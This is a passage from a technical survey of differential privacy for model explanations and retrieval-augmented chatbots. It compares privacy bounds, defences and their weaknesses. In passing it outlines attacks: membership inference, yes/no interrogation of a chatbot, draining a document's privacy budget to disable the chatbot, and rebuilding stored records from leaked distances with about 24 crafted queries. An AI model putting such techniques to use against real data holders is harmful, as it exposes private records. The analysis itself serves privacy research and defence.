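The argument applies to native counterfactuals, similar medical cases and word-for-word quotations from private letters. It also applies to the private values in CF-K's blurred records, since those values stay exact. If only Fiona earns $61,384, that figure can appear only when she is in the data.

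A record that several people share is a different matter. Zhang's formula for groups implies that if m people have identical records, the probability of showing that record is at most

δ × (1 + e^ε + e^2ε + … + e^(m−1)ε)

With ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, the probability that a system shows a record can be at most 0.09% if five people share the record and 95% if 12 do. The system can show it every time only if at least 13 people share it. Differential privacy therefore implies a minimum group size, as k-anonymity does, but its requirement is stricter because all 13 people must share every value shown, including the private ones.

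Generated records can avoid the problem, since a generator might produce Fiona's combination of values by chance even if she weren't in the data. For chatbots that show their sources, Zhang lists three options: remove private content from the citations, restrict the output so it can't contain identifiable text, or give up this guarantee and use another model of disclosure. A hospital that shows real scans to its own doctors under access controls has in effect chosen the third.

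### How well a membership attack can still do

DP also limits every membership attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Pawelczyk and colleagues derive a limit on balanced accuracy for counterfactuals that are private with δ = 0. Since a member's record can make an accusation at most e^ε times more likely, TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR, and so

balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 ≤ 1/2 + TPR × (1 − e^−ε) / 2 ≤ 1/2 + (1 − e^−ε) / 2

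The last step assumes that the attack finds every member (TPR = 1). But the definition works in both directions, so the attack can clear an outsider at most e^ε times as often as it clears a member:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR)

An attack that never cleared a member could therefore never clear an outsider, and would be no better than guessing. Adding the two inequalities gives a tighter limit:

balanced accuracy ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

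The same inequalities limit the share of members that an attack can find at a 1% false positive rate.

| ε | Limit from Pawelczyk and colleagues | Tighter limit | Most members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.548 | 0.525 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.816 | 0.731 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.975 | 0.953 | 20% |
| 10 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 99.9% |

Differential privacy with ε = 1 would rule out the success rate of the best distance attack on generated counterfactuals, which found 5.13% of members. The guarantee rules out almost nothing at ε = 10. Real attacks usually do much worse than these limits allow, but this has to be confirmed by testing.

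### Private counterfactuals and attributions

Huang, Swoopes and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models*, built two defences against the distance attack, both for logistic regression. The first trains the model itself with DP. Counterfactuals computed from that model are post-processing, so they have the same guarantee. At ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, the balanced accuracy of the attacks fell to about 50% in nearly all tests, but the models became almost useless:

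| Accuracy on new records | Heloc (home loans) | MNIST (handwritten digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85% | 94% |
| DP, ε = 1 | 56% | 50% |
| DP, ε = 0.5 | 53% | 48% |

It is not surprising that the distance attack failed, because a model that has learned so little can leak little. At ε = 1, the Heloc model still classified about 80% of its training records correctly. A simple attack that labels a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly would have a balanced accuracy of about 62%. That is well above the 50% of the attacks in the study, though within the limit of 73%. Pawelczyk and colleagues add that private training can move the decision boundary, which makes the advice customers get harder to follow.

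The second defence, Laplace Recourse, leaves the model unchanged and adds noise to the customer's predicted probability before computing the counterfactual. The researchers prefer it because it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. The method as described is not ε-differentially private, although they state that it is. Its last step multiplies the noisy score by the model's ordinary weights, which depend on the training data and have no added noise. The advice therefore follows the exact direction of those weights, and removing one borrower from the training data could change that direction. The post-processing guarantee doesn't cover this step because it uses the unprotected model again.

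The noise also spoils much of the advice. Suppose a customer has a 30% predicted chance of approval and ε = 1. In 37% of cases, the noise pushes that figure to zero or lower, which makes the recommended change infinitely large. In another 41%, it pushes the figure above 50%, as if the customer had already been approved. The researchers noticed that this produced a cluster of extreme values, which shrank as ε rose from 5 to 20.

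A year later, private training looked much better on images. In *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024) took image models that others had pretrained on a large general dataset and used DP only to fine-tune them on five smaller datasets. Without DP, their best attack, which uses the overall size of the attributions, identified about 16% of members on CIFAR-10 and 31% on Food 101 at a 1% false positive rate. With ε between 0.5 and 8, the attack did little or no better than guessing, and they report that the models stayed accurate.

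The difference is probably due to the earlier training. A model that already recognises shapes and textures needs to learn much less from the private images, so noise does less damage. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning images. A bank training on its own loan table may also have no comparable public data for the earlier training. The study did not measure whether the private models' explanations were still useful.

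### Private answers from retrieved documents

A chatbot that never displays its documents can give differentially private answers, because an answer can draw on many documents without repeating any of them. In *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, Koga, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) do this with a vote. Their system, DPSparseVoteRAG, works as follows:

1. The system divides the retrieved documents at random into equal groups.
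2. The language model reads each group separately and proposes the next word of the answer.
3. A noisy test checks whether the groups support the word that the model would have written without any documents. If they do, the system writes that word.
4. If they don't, the system picks a winner from the groups' votes using a randomised method, which uses up part of the privacy budget, the total ε that the operator is willing to spend.

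Each document belongs to one group, so it can change only one vote. A phone number that appears in a single letter gets one vote and will probably lose. This protects the letter's writer, but it also prevents the chatbot from answering a caseworker's question about that letter.

Koga and colleagues tested values of ε from 2 to 40 for a single answer. According to Zhang, the system mostly needed an ε of at least 10 to beat the same model without documents. At ε = 10 per answer, 100 answers have a total ε of 1,000. Zhang calculates that even the best possible accounting would reduce this by less than 0.0001. Better accounting helps more when each answer has a smaller ε. At ε = 1 per answer, it reduces the total for 100 answers from 100 to about 84.

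Later methods spend the budget differently:

| Method | ε in the experiments | What that ε covers | Total ε after 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPSparseVoteRAG | 2 to 40 | One answer | 1,000, at ε = 10 each |
| DP-KSA | 1 to 8 | One answer | 200, at ε = 2 each |
| MURAG | 10 | All answers | 10 |
| DP-SynRAG | 10 | A synthetic copy of the store | 10 |

**DP-KSA**, from *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), has the model write a separate answer from each document. It privately selects words that occur in many of those answers, then writes the final answer from these keywords alone. It starts to outperform a model without documents at an ε of about 2 per answer, which is considerably less privacy loss than voting on each word requires. The privacy loss still adds up with every question.

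*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes **MURAG**, which gives each document its own privacy budget. A question uses some of a document's budget only when the document's similarity to the question exceeds a fixed threshold. Once a document's budget is used up, the system stops retrieving it. The total privacy loss therefore depends on how often each document is used, not on the total number of questions. A variant, MURAG-ADA, uses part of the budget to choose a threshold for each question, so that fewer documents have their budgets reduced unnecessarily.

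Wu and colleagues report that their methods answer hundreds of questions with reasonable accuracy at a total ε of about 10, which none of the other methods they tested could do. They used three small models, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. The questions included 100 from patients, which the chatbot answered using about 200,000 stored medical conversations.

The budget lasts because the questions seldom need the same documents. In two of the question sets, most documents were relevant to only one or two of the 100 questions. According to Zhang, the reported setting let each document serve just one question. But a bank's customers ask about the same few subjects, so the first question about late fees could use up the most relevant letters. Someone could also ask such questions deliberately to make the chatbot useless.

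**DP-SynRAG** uses its privacy budget once, before anyone asks a question. It groups documents with similar keywords and has a language model write new documents, choosing each word from the combined, noisy predictions for a whole group. Answering from these documents is post-processing, so the system can answer any number of questions without using more of the budget. The bank could also show the synthetic documents as sources, which none of the other methods allows with real ones. But the user couldn't check a claim against the original letter, because the source shown would be an invented one. Later answers also can't draw on any detail that the synthetic documents leave out.

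### What an ε of 10 protects

A total ε of 10 allows an almost perfect membership attack, but it can still protect a secret that is hard to guess. Someone who guesses a nine-digit phone number at random has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. With δ = 0, as in MURAG, an ε of 10 can multiply that chance by at most about 22,000, to one in 45,000. An ε of 1,000 sets no meaningful limit.

If a language model can narrow Fiona's income to ten likely figures, it starts with a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly, and a factor of 22,000 is more than enough to allow certainty. An ε of 10 therefore protects account numbers much better than it protects facts that an informed attacker could nearly guess.

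The guarantee also depends on δ, which DP-SynRAG sets to one in 1,000 and DPSparseVoteRAG to one in 10,000 per answer. With a store of 200,000 conversations, the definition would permit a system to publish about 200 of them in full at the first setting and about 20 at the second. The design of these two methods prevents this, but the guarantee alone would not.

All these figures describe the protection of one document, but a person may have written several. Zhang gives the example of a patient with 20 records in a system with ε = 10 per document. The general limit for that patient is only ε = 200. The allowance δ grows even faster. With ε = 10 and δ = 1/10,000, two documents are enough to raise δ to 2.2, which is meaningless as a limit on a probability. The bank could merge all of a customer's letters into one document, but it would have to know who wrote each one, and the search would then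 return the whole file. The medical data used in these tests doesn't show how many conversations belong to the same patient.

Wu and colleagues also ran the Interrogation Attack, the yes/no-question attack described earlier, and report that their methods defend against it at ε = 10. The formal limit at ε = 10 would allow the attack to succeed, so the evidence that MURAG hides membership comes from this test.

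### DeepLeak and protection without a guarantee

Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) rely entirely on testing in *DeepLeak*. Their toolkit repeatedly runs a membership attack on an explanation method and changes the method's settings, looking for ones that leak little and keep the explanations stable. For methods without adjustable settings, it clips extreme attribution scores, deletes weak ones and adds noise. Across 15 methods and three image datasets, they report that the toolkit reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. It doesn't require retraining the model, unlike private training, which reduced the same models' usefulness by 2.5% to 10%. They state that DeepLeak offers no formal guarantee.

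The table shows the share of members that the attack identified on CIFAR-10 at a 0.1% false positive rate. Private training used ε = 8. SmoothGrad and LIME produce attributions, Anchors finds a set of features sufficient to determine the decision, and ProtoDash shows representative examples from a dataset.

| | No defence | DeepLeak | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 10.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
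| LIME | 10.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Anchors | 45.4% | 14.2% | 41.8% |
| ProtoDash | 14.9% | 0% | 13.8% |

Private training did almost nothing to reduce leakage from ProtoDash. This fits Oksuz and colleagues' point that the privacy guarantee covers explanations computed only from the model, while a method that shows examples has to read a dataset again. But private training also did little for Anchors, which needs only the model, so another factor may be involved.

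One possible explanation is how the attack was trained. Ben Hmida and colleagues trained it on members and non-members from different distributions. When they drew both from the same distribution, the attack found at most 0.5% of members with any of the seven methods they tried. If the members and non-members in the final test also differed in kind, the attack may partly have detected a different kind of picture, and both the leakage and the reductions would be weaker evidence about membership than they appear.

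The 3.3% figure also warrants caution because Ben Hmida and colleagues measure usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that was identical for every customer would get a perfect score by this measure.

ProtoDash also shows why a measured leakage of zero can mislead. After DeepLeak's adjustments, the attack found no members, but ProtoDash still displays real examples. If these come from the training data, anyone who recognises a person in one knows that the person is in the training data. DeepLeak is a reasonable choice for a bank that already shows attributions and can't use private training, but it doesn't make exemplars safe.

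### Hiding the customer's question from the bank

Some research on "private" counterfactual retrieval protects the customer who asks for a counterfactual, but not the person whose record it returns. In *Private Counterfactual Retrieval With Immutable Features*, Meel, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024) consider a refused applicant who wants to find the most similar accepted record, with some features, such as nationality, kept the same. The applicant doesn't want to reveal their details to the bank again, perhaps because the bank limits the number of applications.

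The bank stores identical copies of its accepted records on three servers that don't communicate with each other. The applicant masks their details with random numbers and sends a differently masked version to each server. Each server uses its version to compute a number for every stored record and returns these numbers. The applicant combines the three replies to cancel the random numbers and work out which record is nearest, then fetches it with a protocol that hides the choice. No single server learns the applicant's details, which features have to stay the same, or which record the applicant received.

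If Lisa used this system, she would still receive Fiona's record, and the bank would not know it had disclosed the record. She would also learn her distance from other accepted customers. Meel and colleagues acknowledge and measure this leak. Of their two schemes, the one that needs only one round of messages leaks more.

Repeated requests could make the leak much worse. If a record has d numerical features, its distances from d + 1 suitably chosen points determine all of its values. With 23 features, an applicant could therefore reconstruct every accepted record by sending 24 different sets of invented details, provided the bank kept the records in the same order. The bank could count the requests, but it couldn't tell that the details were invented, because the system is designed to hide applicants' details from it.
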